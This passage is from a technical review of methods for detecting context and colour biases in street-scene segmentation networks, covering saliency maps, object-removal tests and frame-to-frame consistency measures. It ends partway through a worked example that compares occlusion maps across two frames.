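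Grid saliency scored above 0.9 for localisation with both the strong and the weak bias, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all scored close to 0.5. Grid saliency also gave the tied digits clearly higher detection scores than the others, and with the weak bias, its scores roughly matched the pattern of drops in each digit's IoU.

Plain gradients and SmoothGrad could not detect the bias reliably. Their scores depended heavily on the planted texture, and with some textures the maps highlighted the wrong half more strongly. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to the methods' sensitivity to fine patterns. Integrated gradients detected the bias about as well as grid saliency, but it also gave high scores to digits with no planted bias. An engineer would need a threshold to separate biased from unbiased digits, and one low enough to catch a weak bias could also flag many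 unbiased classes.

Grid saliency missed one effect, the trouble with fours, because it detects only context that supports a label, and the nine's texture counted against the label "four".

### From digits to street scenes

A localisation score above 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because the choice was only between two halves of the image. The mask had 4 by 4 cells of 16 by 16 pixels, so the border between the two textures ran exactly along cell edges, which the outlines of objects in a street would not do. The planted texture also filled half the image, whereas the evidence in a street scene may be as small as a handlebar.

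Each network had only one planted bias, but in real traffic riders, bicycles and cycle lanes tend to appear together, and a network may use any of them. Grid saliency can leave out duplicate evidence, so a map that highlights the bicycle doesn't rule out reliance on the lane. The localisation score also can't be computed on real images, because it requires knowing where the bias is.

The result held for three versions of U-Net with different encoders, all convolutional. The experiment is seven years old and included no transformers. The gradient-based methods used for comparison all worked on pixels, so the experiment provides no evidence about class activation maps or relevance propagation.

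Researchers have since planted biases in photographs. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) trained segmentation networks to label land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. In one training set the type of bird and the background were unrelated, and in the other they matched 95 per cent of the time. The test images contained every combination equally often. For networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the table gives the percentage of bird pixels labelled correctly, labelled as the wrong type of bird, or missed.

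| Encoder | Background in training | Correct | Wrong type of bird | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Unrelated | 91.6 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Convolutional | 95% match | 83.4 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| Transformer | Unrelated | 91.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Transformer | 95% match | 87.1 | 10.0 | 2.9 |

The bias mostly made the networks give the bird the wrong label, though they still found nearly all of its pixels. Achara and colleagues saw the same kind of error with cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. A driving network that confuses riders with pedestrians could fail in the same way, outlining the person accurately but giving the wrong label. Even with no planted link, 5.7 per cent of the pixels had the wrong bird label, so an engineer could not blame the background for every such error.

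Achara and colleagues did not test saliency maps, though their images would make a harder test than the digits. The planted cue is the whole scene, however, so a map could show that context mattered but would have no particular object to highlight. They instead propose a risk score based on how evenly the network divides its probability between the two possible animals. Wrong labels were concentrated in the tenth of images with the highest risk. A runtime monitor could compute the score, since it needs neither true labels nor a saliency map, but the score does not identify the cause of an error.

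*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) introduces another dataset, closer to driving, of synthetic images showing sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. The mix of vehicles and settings differs between training and testing, and most standard methods for making networks robust to such shifts failed almost completely. The task is to classify one vehicle per image, and the aim is to reduce the bias, so the results do not yet show whether a saliency map would have exposed it.

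Two studies of image classification varied the strength of a bias and tracked how the saliency maps changed. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the model learned to use a small patch as a shortcut to the label "dog". As the patch became more common in training, the model labelled more ships with the patch as dogs, and a larger share of the most salient pixels fell inside it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports a similar shift for photographs of faces, where the maps strongly highlighted gender-related areas such as the lower face when the spurious correlation was strong, and moved towards the hair as it weakened. On chest X-rays, where the shortcut was more diffuse, the maps were less concentrated.

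### Biases that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person reading the maps doesn't know. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

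They also checked that each network had learned its bias. They took images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the planted signal and counted how many switched to the class tied to that signal. A network counted as biased if more than 85 per cent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for every signal and class.

The study compared maps with a similarity index on which two unrelated images score close to 0. Scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

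| Method | Biased network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Normal network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | No tag present: similarity between the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column represents an engineer who already suspects the tag and chooses images that contain it. The maps highlight the tag in these images, but the second column shows that they highlight it only somewhat less when the network does not use it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the tag more closely in the normal network (0.76) than in the biased one (0.71). Integrated gradients had a similar weakness in the digit experiment, where it produced high scores for digits without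 a planted bias.

The last column represents an engineer who does not suspect a bias and looks only at images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the bias to this engineer. Their figures support this most clearly for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely differ between the two networks. The other three methods score below 0.4, so their maps did differ, but the difference may be of little use. An engineer usually has no normal network to compare with, and a changed map of an untagged hand gives no hint of a tag. In an accompanying user study, participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject biased networks with any of the explanations.

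In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the similarity measure itself. They constructed ideal maps, which highlighted exactly what each network used, and compared them with maps of pure noise. The measure for unsuspected biases gave the ideal maps 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so it barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal classifiers on simple drawn shapes, then trained the second network to tell whether a saliency map came from a biased or a normal classifier. On maps from classifiers it had not seen, the second network was right 80 per cent of the time for a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise over the whole image, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When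 the image came from an unaffected class and did not contain the signal, accuracy fell to between 59 and 69 per cent.

The maps therefore contain traces of a bias that people often can't see. However, the second network had learned from dozens of classifiers with the same bias, an advantage that an engineer facing an unsuspected bias would not have. A team could prepare such a detector only for a bias it had already thought of.

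Neither study tested segmentation, and all four map methods in the study by Adebayo and colleagues were gradient-based. Grid saliency might do better, because its detection score can identify a class that depends unusually heavily on context before anyone has guessed which context. In the digit experiment, though, every biased image of the digit tied to the planted texture contained that texture. If a driving network has learned to associate a mark on one camera's lens with trucks, a saliency method may not detect the association in frames from a camera with a clean lens.

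### Biases without a location

The methods tested by Adebayo and colleagues did worst with the blurred background. They could not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew about it. Blur changes how a large area looks instead of occupying a definite spot as a tag does. Colour poses a similar problem in street scenes, because a map can highlight a tree without showing whether the network used its green colour or its branches.

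Engineers can measure such a bias by changing the images. In *Just Drive*, Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) trained a DeepLabV3 network on ordinary Cityscapes images and tested it on altered validation images. They planted no bias, because they suspected that the training data already encouraged reliance on colour, and they used no saliency maps. They also trained a second version with an extra output for recovering the colours from the network's internal features. They penalised features that made this possible, aiming to make the network "unlearn" colour.

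| Test images | Ordinary network, mIoU (%) | Network trained to unlearn colour, mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Greyscale | 36.2 | 37.5 |
| Random colour changes | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| Inverted colours | 8.5 | 13.7 |
| Synthetic fog | 52.8 | 54.0 |
| Synthetic rain | 39.4 | 38.9 |

In greyscale, the ordinary network's IoU fell only from 93.6 to 88.7 per cent for flat surfaces such as road, but from 66.5 to 29.8 per cent for people. Unlearning raised the IoU for people to 39.4 per cent, a larger improvement than the one in average IoU.

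The fall to 8.5 per cent exaggerates the role of colour. Inverting an image also turns a bright sky dark and produces scenes unlike any in the training data, so some of the fall may come from the change in brightness or from unfamiliarity. The greyscale test is better evidence because it keeps outlines and much of the shading. Recolouring only the trees and checking whether their labels change would be better still.

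Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, trained separate networks on versions of Cityscapes and two other datasets that kept only some of the cues, such as shape without texture. To isolate colour, they used networks that processed each pixel in isolation. Neither shape nor texture clearly dominated, and shape with colour but no texture worked surprisingly well, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks trained on shape did better on small objects and along object borders. These results show what a network can learn from each cue alone, but a network trained on complete images may still depend mostly on colour.

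## Audits of networks trained on real street images

Nobody planted a bias in Cityscapes, so an audit of a network trained on it can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers compute saliency maps for many frames, total them by class and look for reliance that seems disproportionate. The totals can suggest a bias, but confirming it requires changing the image or the network and checking whether the predicted label also changes.

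### Salient context in 500 frames

Hoyer and colleagues audited a network with grid saliency, their search for the smallest context that restores a region's score. The network was DeepLabv3+, a convolutional design, with a lightweight encoder, MobileNetV2. They used the 500 Cityscapes validation images, which the network had not learned from, to see how it was likely to behave on the road.

For each frame and class, they made context maps for all objects that were large enough. They looked up the true class of every salient pixel, added up the saliency for each class over all frames, and divided each sum by the total saliency. Suppose one rider map has 300 units of saliency on bicycles and 100 on road, and another has 20 on bicycles and 80 on buildings. Bicycles then supply 320 of the 500 units, or 64 per cent. Averaging the two frames' shares would give about 48 per cent instead, so frames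 with more saliency have more influence on the result.

A class's share means little by itself because road and buildings surround most objects in a street, so Hoyer and colleagues compared it with each object's ordinary surroundings. They expanded the predicted objects' outlines until the added area reached 400,000 pixels, about a fifth of the frame, and counted the classes inside it.

For riders, saliency shifted from road, vegetation and buildings mainly to bicycles. For cars, it shifted from buildings and vegetation to road, sidewalk and other cars. For bicycles, saliency was higher on sidewalk than on road. This pattern could be worth testing, because a network that associates bicycles with sidewalks might do worse when one is in a traffic lane.

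The statistics behind these patterns use 249 frames for cars and 105 for bicycles, but only 45 for people, 39 for riders and 16 for motorcycles. They leave out every frame with an empty context map, which was typical of large, clearly visible cars and pedestrians. The shares therefore describe which context the network used when it needed some, but not how often it needed any.

### Riders labelled as pedestrians

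The researchers then repeated the count for errors. Each target region was now a patch of at least 625 pixels with a particular combination of true class and predicted label, and the map explained the predicted label. These are some of the results for riders and pedestrians, with shares of salient context in per cent:

| True class | Network's label | Frames | Bicycle | Building | Road | Person |
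|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22 | 11 | 17 | 2 |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Person | Person | 217 | 3 | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

When the network labels a rider as a person, the bicycle share falls from 22 to 10 per cent and the building share rises from 11 to 24 per cent. When it labels a pedestrian as a rider, the bicycle share rises from 3 to 18 per cent. Hoyer and colleagues consider these shifts reasonable explanations of the errors. On this reading, the network mislabelled the rider because it missed the bicycle and relied on the buildings instead.

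However, the maps in the first row show context that supports "rider", while those in the second show context that supports "person". Buildings also make up 22 per cent of the salient context for correctly labelled pedestrians, almost the same share as for the mislabelled riders. Context that supports "person" may generally include about this share of buildings, even when motion blur or an unusual posture caused the error. To find out, the researchers could compute a second map of the mislabelled patches for the label "rider" and see whether the bicycle still supports it.

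The patches may also come from different parts of the body. A single cyclist can contribute to both rows, because the network sometimes labels the legs as rider and the upper body as person. The legs are next to the bicycle, while the head and shoulders often have a building behind them. This difference in position could explain some of the shift from bicycles to buildings.

Comparing each patch with its surroundings would help to separate these possibilities, but the error statistics include no such baseline, so readers cannot tell from them whether 24 per cent is a high proportion of building for the places where these patches occur.

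The coarse mask makes the figures even less precise, since each of its cells has more than six times the area of the smallest patches. If the mask keeps a cell because it contains a handlebar, any road or building in that cell also counts as salient.

### Poles in front of buildings

The missing baseline matters even more for poles:

| True class | Network's label | Frames | Building | Vegetation | Sidewalk |
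|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Pole | 410 | 23 | 28 | 10 |
| Pole | Building | 324 | 57 | 7 | 2 |
| Pole | Vegetation | 145 | 8 | 63 | 3 |

These figures could arise even if buildings do not make the network mistake poles for buildings, because a pole that the network labels as building probably has a building behind it. Suppose buildings make up 25 per cent of the surroundings of correctly labelled poles and 60 per cent of the surroundings of those labelled as building. Dividing the salient shares by these percentages gives 0.92 and 0.95, so buildings would be about as salient for their share of the surroundings in the errors as in the correct cases. If buildings made up only 30 per cent of the surroundings of the mislabelled poles, the ratio for the errors would be 1.9, which would be a good reason to suspect a bias.

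Context can also include the rest of the same object. If the network labels the top of a pole as building and the bottom correctly, the bottom counts as context for the top. This has little effect on the shares for poles, which are thin, but a larger effect for cars. When the network labels part of a car as person, cars supply 28 per cent of the salient context, compared with 6 per cent for correctly labelled cars. The salient car is the one that contains the patch, so the higher share is not evidence that other cars nearby cause the error.

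Networks draw heavily on the rest of an object when classifying one of its pixels. *OCNet* (2018) presents a segmentation network that learns how much each pixel should draw on every other pixel. In randomly chosen Cityscapes frames, most of the weight for a pixel on a bus went to other pixels on the bus. An audit of errors could avoid confusing the rest of the object with its surroundings by counting the two separately.

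To test whether the building behind a mislabelled pole contributed to the error, an engineer could replace the building with trees and leave the pole's pixels unchanged. If the label changes to pole, the building was probably involved. The network may have learned that things surrounded by building are usually building, which would be a context bias, or a grey pole may be hard to see against a grey wall.

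Replacing the wall with one of a different colour would help to distinguish poor contrast from context bias. Poor contrast is the more likely cause if the label also changes to pole with the new wall, while context bias is more likely if it changes only with the trees. The engineer should also make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the frame, to check that the label doesn't change regardless of what is edited.

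### Removing cars from the street

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested a segmentation network this way on a large scale, without saliency maps. They used UPerNet, a convolutional network trained on indoor and outdoor scenes from ADE20K. They removed one object at a time, used a second network to fill the gap with plausible background, and measured whether the IoU of the remaining classes changed by more than a set threshold.

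Removing a car affected the road's IoU in 21 per cent of cases and the sidewalk's in 22 per cent. The measure counts both increases and decreases, so not all of these cases are failures. In one example, the network labelled part of the road as sidewalk after the car was removed. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the network often used cars to tell road from sidewalk.

Most removals had no effect on most classes. Shetty and colleagues take this as evidence that the network was responding to the missing objects and not to flaws in the filled areas, because such flaws would have disturbed every class. They also compared real photographs with and without cars, which required no editing. The second row of the table is for a network trained partly on images with objects removed.

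| Training | Road IoU, cars present | Road IoU, no cars | Sidewalk IoU, cars present | Sidewalk IoU, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| With objects removed | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The ordinary network did much worse without cars, but streets without cars may be harder for other reasons, such as unpaved surfaces or unclear kerbs. Retraining the network reduced the gap between photographs with and without cars from 0.18 to 0.14 for road and from 0.27 to 0.19 for sidewalk, which gives a better idea of how much the missing cars matter. Reliance on cars therefore probably explains some of the gap, though perhaps not most of it.

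Removal tests also have weaknesses. *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images into driving actions, recommends realistic filling over blacked-out areas, because a black shape is unlike anything in normal driving. But *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) warns that effects outside the removed area can still imply that the object is there. For instance, a bicycle's shadow might keep the rider score high after the bicycle has been removed.

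The filling model also has its own biases, such as a tendency to produce smooth asphalt. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) checked for this by recreating all 1,306 of its edited scenes with a second model of a different type, and its main finding held. An audit of a segmentation network could use the same check.

### Concepts that depend on the background

There are far too many possible cues to remove each one from every frame. Dreyer and colleagues use L-CRP to compute context scores, which measure how much of the relevance of each concept, or internal channel, falls outside the object. These scores can suggest which cues to try removing.

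On Cityscapes, they applied the method to a U-Net that reached an mIoU of only 35.1 per cent on frames reduced to 512 by 256 pixels. The networks that Varghese and colleagues tested scored more than twice as high on the same dataset. A network as weak as this U-Net may rely on context in ways that a better one would not.

Dreyer and colleagues first checked that the concepts L-CRP ranks highly matter to the prediction. They switched off channels one after another, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much the logits of the predicted region changed. For the U-Net, the rankings from three relevance rules scored between 4.3 and 4.9 on their measure, where higher is better, and a ranking by plain gradients scored 4.8. Rankings by channel activation strength scored about 3.

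This supports using relevance to choose which concepts to inspect, but even with the rule that selects the fewest channels, an engineer would still have to examine about 22 per cent of the U-Net's channels to account for 80 per cent of the relevance.

To check the context scores, the researchers disturbed the background and measured how each concept's relevance changed. If R is the relevance in the original image and R′ the relevance afterwards, the concept's sensitivity is

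|R − R′| / max(|R|, |R′|),

averaged over the images. A fall from 4 to 1 gives 0.75. They used grey, random colours and two kinds of noise, each at full and half strength. A good context score should be high for the concepts that are sensitive to the background.

The correlation between the context score and sensitivity was 0.55 for the Cityscapes U-Net and 0.80 for YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects in everyday photographs. Squaring these correlations shows that the context score accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in sensitivity for the U-Net and 64 per cent for YOLOv5. A simpler context score based on channel activity did nearly as well for the U-Net, with a correlation of 0.50.

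Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the network's predictions depend on a cue, because the check measures changes in relevance, not in the predictions. A concept could lose all its relevance when the background changes while the network's labels stay the same. The context score is therefore better suited to choosing which cues to test than to proving that the network depends on them.

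Dreyer and colleagues carried out a full test in one case, though it involved neither driving nor segmentation. They noticed that YOLOv6, another object detector, used concepts associated with dogs when detecting frisbees. When they removed the dog from a photograph and filled the gap, the detector no longer found the frisbee.

They also switched off the dog concepts inside the network. This lowered the frisbee logit by about 6 per cent in photographs with a dog and made no significant difference in those without one. The photographs without a dog serve as a control, showing that switching off those channels doesn't damage frisbee detection in general. The modest average effect suggests that the missed frisbee was an extreme case.

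In another example, the detector's reliance on context matched how often objects appeared together in the training data. Surfboards appeared with a person 97 per cent of the time, while people appeared with a surfboard 5 per cent of the time. Switching off person concepts affected surfboard detections more than switching off surfboard concepts affected person detections. Engineers could use similar counts to decide which pairs of classes to test first in a driving network.

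### Maps that mostly repeat the segmentation

L-CRP was developed partly because ordinary attribution maps often just resemble the predicted mask. For example, in *OD-XAI* (2022), researchers at Nirma University and elsewhere trained three networks to separate road from everything else, using 289 images from the KITTI driving dataset. The networks' Grad-CAM maps looked very similar to their predictions.

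They also made saliency maps for a network they had trained only briefly, and suggest that such maps can expose its mistakes. But the mistakes were already visible in the predicted segmentation. The maps would have helped more if they had shown why the network made those mistakes.

Vinogradova and colleagues got somewhat more informative maps by applying Seg-Grad-CAM to the middle layers of a U-Net trained on Cityscapes. The map for a single pixel labelled as a flat surface mostly highlighted similar pixels of the same class. The map for all the sky in another frame highlighted a tree most strongly, and the researchers suggest that trees may be highly informative for recognising sky.

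The network could plausibly be using the tree to label the sky, since treetops often border the sky, but the map is weak evidence for this. Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge that Seg-Grad-CAM can highlight areas too far away to have affected the chosen pixels, and they present only two example maps and no quantitative test. A direct test would be to replace the tree with a building and check whether the sky's labels change.

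### The contribution of colour bands

Saliency maps usually combine a pixel's colour values into one score, so they can't show which part of the spectrum mattered. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers*, looked into this with a camera that records 25 bands, mostly in the near infrared. Extra bands can help to separate materials that look alike to an ordinary camera. The researchers trained the same U-Net design on one, three and all 25 bands, with these results on the test images (IoU in per cent):

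| Bands | Road | Road markings | Vegetation | Sky | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.75 | 91.04 | 89.34 | 91.94 | 70.29 |
| 3 | 98.48 | 93.24 | 91.90 | 92.86 | 77.23 |
| 25 | 98.11 | 89.27 | 94.12 | 92.00 | 80.94 |

The 25-band network did best on vegetation and the varied "other" class, but worst on road markings. The three-band network's bands lie mainly in the infrared, so it does not represent an ordinary colour camera.

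To compare the three networks, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues examined the features that feed directly into the final layer, matching them across networks by the weights that each class gives them. They decided against class activation maps because the values in those maps generally don't add up to the class score. In the one-band and three-band networks, a feature that supports road markings was also active away from the pavement. The corresponding feature in the 25-band network was not active there, but its edges were less sharp.

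The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra bands, because only the 25-band images were normalised. The researchers divided each pixel's values by their sum, which reduces the difference between sun and shade but also weakens edges. They attribute the poorer results for road markings to this step. The better results for vegetation could come from the bands, the normalisation or both.

The study also compares three separate networks, so it doesn't show how much any one band contributes within a network. Replacing one band at a time with its average value and measuring the drop in each class's IoU would give a first estimate.

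### Transformer networks

All the saliency audits above used convolutional networks, and there seems to be no comparable audit of a transformer on street scenes. One technical obstacle is that SegFormer's attention design breaks the assumptions behind attention rollout, as *CanopyFormer* (2026), a study of forest images, points out. The study adds that researchers usually judge attention maps by eye.

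The closest work tests whole networks on altered images. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) studied 23 segmentation networks, including eight vision transformers, on Cityscapes and ADE20K. In one version of each image, they smoothed away texture but kept strong outlines. In another, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the original, which kept texture but broke up shapes.

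If Q_S is a network's mIoU on the shape images and Q_T its mIoU on the texture images, the shape bias is

(Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t),

where s and t are the averages of Q_S and Q_T over all the networks tested. Suppose a network scores 0.40 on shape images, where the average is 0.30, and 0.20 on texture images, where the average is also 0.20. Its shape bias is 1.33 / 2.33, or about 0.57. Heinert and colleagues interpret values above 0.5 as a preference for shape. Because of the two averages, though, the value really compares a network with the others in the test, and adding different networks could move it to the other side of 0.5.

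For segmentation, they found that performance on texture images was less useful for predicting how well a network copes with corrupted images. In the single-cue experiments by Mütze and colleagues, the ranking of the cues hardly changed between a convolutional network and a transformer, which gives some reason to expect that both designs rely similarly on shape and texture. The ranking provides little evidence about context, such as whether a transformer needs the bicycle to recognise the rider. An engineer could test that by removing bicycles from the same Cityscapes frames for both kinds of network.

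## Video evidence on frame-to-frame inconsistency

An audit of single frames can miss a fault that is obvious in video. A network may label a cyclist as rider, then as person, then as rider again within a fraction of a second. If only one of those frames is annotated, the network's score depends on which one.

### Why a label changes when the object hardly does

Most segmentation networks process each frame separately, so a pixel's label doesn't depend on the previous frame. Suppose the rider logit on a cyclist's shoulder is 2.1 and the person logit is 2.0. If the light changes slightly and the rider logit falls to 1.9, the label becomes person. *Single-frame Regularization for Temporally Stable CNNs* (2019) attributes abrupt changes between frames to this kind of sensitivity to small differences in pixel values.

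Successive frames also differ more than they seem. A car at 50 km/h travels about 80 centimetres between two frames of a Cityscapes clip, so a cyclist ahead changes size slightly and covers different pixels. Rebol and Knöbelreiter (2020), in *Frame-To-Frame Consistent Semantic Segmentation*, name changing illumination and occlusion as causes of inconsistency. If a parked car hides the bicycle for a few frames, the network may lose much of its evidence for "rider" even though the cyclist's pixels look the same.

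Flicker can affect the rest of the vehicle's software. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) gives examples from networks that map the road as the vehicle drives. In one scene, three vehicles blocked the view of a road boundary, and the planner chose a straight path that would have taken the vehicle into the kerb. In another, the predicted path of the vehicle ahead changed as soon as the network detected an intersection.

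### Carrying labels forward with optical flow

Comparing the labels at the same pixel in two frames would count ordinary movement as inconsistency. In their 2020 paper, Varghese and colleagues correct for movement with optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between frames. They segment both frames, shift the earlier labels along the flow and measure the overlap with the current labels:

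TCₜ = mIoU(yₜ, ŷₜ).

Here yₜ stands for the current labels and ŷₜ for the shifted ones. The mean temporal consistency (mTC) is the average over a video, and calculating it requires no true labels.

Suppose a row of ten pixels shows a cyclist on a road, and the cyclist moves two pixels to the right:

| | Road | Rider | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier labels | 1–2, 7–10 | 3–6 | none |
| Earlier labels after the shift | 1–4, 9–10 | 5–8 | none |
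| Current labels | 1–4, 9–10 | 5–7 | 8 |

The IoU between the last two rows is 1 for road, 3/4 for rider and 0 for person, so TC is about 0.58. A single changed pixel lowers the score this much because it adds a class with no overlap. Without the shift, TC would be 0.30, mostly because of the movement. The method also has a weakness at pixels 3 and 4, which have no true counterpart in the earlier frame because the cyclist was hiding that part of the road.

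Varghese and colleagues tested five networks on three Cityscapes videos from Stuttgart and one clip from CamVid, an older driving dataset. They checked whether temporal consistency (TC) rose and fell with accuracy (mIoU) over the course of each video. On CamVid, which has true labels, the correlation between TC and mIoU ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. The Stuttgart videos have no true labels, so the researchers used the output of their strongest network, HRNetv2, instead. The correlation on those videos ranged from 0.54 to 0.95.

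These correlations are within a single network over time, so they don't justify using consistency to rank different networks. On the first Stuttgart video, ICNet and DeepLabv3+ both had an mTC of 72.7 per cent, but measured against HRNetv2's labels, ICNet's mIoU was 52.6 per cent and DeepLabv3+'s was 64.5 per cent.

An observer in the vehicle would need a threshold for how far TC can drop before it sends a warning. Engineers would have to reset this threshold whenever they changed the flow method, because mTC for one network on CamVid was 0.72 with one method and 0.88 with another. Estimating the flow also took between 0.36 and 12.91 seconds per pair of images, while Cityscapes frames arrive every 0.06 seconds. Varghese and colleagues did not test whether such warnings would prevent any errors. A drop in TC doesn't show which of the two labels was wrong.

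### Matching pixels by appearance

*Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation*, by Zhang, Borse and colleagues, measures consistency without optical flow. The method uses a network trained on general photographs to describe each pixel's appearance. For each pixel, it finds the most similar pixel anywhere in the other frame, then the most similar one with the same predicted label. The pixel's consistency is the second similarity divided by the first, adjusted for each frame's average. Before adjustment, the ratio is 1 if the best match has the same label. If the best match scores 0.9 and the best match with the same label scores 0.6, the ratio is about 0.67.

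True labels should score close to 1 on any good measure of frame-to-frame consistency. On MIT DriveSeg, a driving video with every frame labelled, they scored 0.985 with perceptual consistency but only 0.868 with a measure based on optical flow. Errors in the estimated flow evidently made correct labels look inconsistent.

Zhang and colleagues also used KITTI, where the true flow is known, to calculate the consistency that a perfect flow method would give. For a network trained on DriveSeg, perceptual consistency correlated with this reference at 0.86, compared with 0.79 for estimated flow. For a network trained on Cityscapes, estimated flow correlated slightly better (0.71 versus 0.68), but perceptual consistency still ranked the frames more accurately.

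The looser matching could hide some flicker. If a cyclist's label changes to person while another cyclist in the frame keeps the label rider, the matching can still pair the first cyclist's pixels with similar-looking pixels labelled rider. To diagnose errors on a particular object, an engineer would therefore still need to follow it from frame to frame.

### Networks that use earlier frames

A network can also reduce flicker by using earlier frames as input. In a 2026 study, Varghese and colleagues modified the attention step of two transformer designs, SegFormer and UMixFormer. Attention compares a query from each image patch with keys from the other patches, then mixes their values according to the result. Their version, spatio-temporal attention, takes its queries from the current frame only. Its keys and values are sums over the current frame and the two before it, with weights of 1,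 0.8 and 0.64.

The table compares each modified network with its single-frame version on Cityscapes and BDD100k. Both versions were trained on the same images. Each cell gives the single-frame network's result first and the modified network's second, in per cent. B0 is a compact model and B3 is a large one.

| Network | Cityscapes mIoU | Cityscapes mTC | BDD100k mIoU | BDD100k mTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
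| SegFormer-B0 | 72.81 → 74.31 | 75.72 → 77.08 | 51.40 → 51.64 | 71.40 → 80.60 |
| SegFormer-B3 | 80.55 → 81.93 | 76.05 → 77.37 | 59.79 → 61.55 | 84.74 → 88.28 |
| UMixFormer-B0 | 75.12 → 76.00 | 80.91 → 81.38 | 54.31 → 55.38 | 74.62 → 77.41 |
| UMixFormer-B3 | 82.45 → 83.82 | 82.06 → 84.67 | 61.88 → 62.90 | 86.45 → 89.63 |

Both scores improved in every comparison, but the frame rate fell by 15 to 17 per cent. Consistency rose by only 0.47 to 2.61 points on Cityscapes. The largest gain was 9.20 points, for SegFormer-B0 on BDD100k, and the next largest was 3.54.

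The consistency scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable. BDD100k videos have 30 frames per second and Cityscapes clips have 17, so less changes between consecutive BDD100k frames. This may partly explain why SegFormer-B3 was more consistent on BDD100k, even though it was about 20 points less accurate there than on Cityscapes.

In a test with UMixFormer-B0 on Cityscapes, using more history stopped helping after three frames, where both scores peaked. Varghese and colleagues explain that features from older frames correspond to places the objects have since left.

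### Consistently wrong labels

The SegFormer-B0 result on BDD100k also shows that consistency can improve greatly with little gain in accuracy: consistency rose by 9.20 points, but mIoU rose by only 0.24. A network could even be perfectly consistent and still useless if it labelled every pixel as road in every frame.

Rebol and Knöbelreiter measured this problem directly. They added a ConvLSTM, a layer that carries features from one frame to the next, to a small network called ESPNet. They then looked only at pixels whose reference label stayed the same in two successive frames, and counted how many kept the same predicted label and how many of those were wrong. The reference labels for this count came from a stronger network. The results are in per cent:

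| Version | mIoU | Same label in both frames | Same label, but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 45.2 | 95.5 | 3.8 |
| An early version with ConvLSTM | 46.5 | 97.6 | 5.4 |
| Best version with ConvLSTM | 57.9 | 98.7 | 2.7 |

In the early version, consistency rose by 2.1 points, but 1.6 of those points came from pixels that now had the same wrong label in both frames. The best version reduced both inconsistency and consistent errors, so the trade-off is avoidable. Its training included a penalty for changing labels between frames, which applied only where the network was right in at least one of the two, so that the network was not rewarded for repeating a mistake.

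Errors that persist across frames are a serious gap for a runtime monitor that detects flicker. A cyclist labeled "person" in every frame would never trigger the monitor, and a network that uses earlier frames might keep the wrong label for longer.

### Comparing saliency maps from two frames

Consistency scores show that a label changed but not why. Saliency maps might help explain this flicker, but no published driving study appears to have tested them for that purpose. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have tested separately, but its value for diagnosing flicker is unproven.

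Suppose a cyclist's label changes from rider to person between two frames. An engineer uses the cyclist's outline in each frame as the target region and explains the same score in both, the rider logit minus the person logit. If the engineer instead explained each frame's predicted label, one map would be for "rider" and the other for "person", and they could differ even if the network had used the same evidence.

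The engineer then shifts the earlier map along the optical flow and subtracts it from the current one:

Δ(p) = Mₜ(p) − M̂ₜ(p),

where Mₜ is the current map and M̂ₜ is the shifted one. Positive values mark evidence for "rider" that appeared or grew stronger, and negative values mark evidence that weakened or vanished.

Suppose the maps come from occlusion, with these results:

| | Earlier frame | Current frame | Change |
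|---|---|---|---|
| Rider logit minus person logit | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Drop when the bicycle is covered | 1.8 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Drop when the arms are covered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
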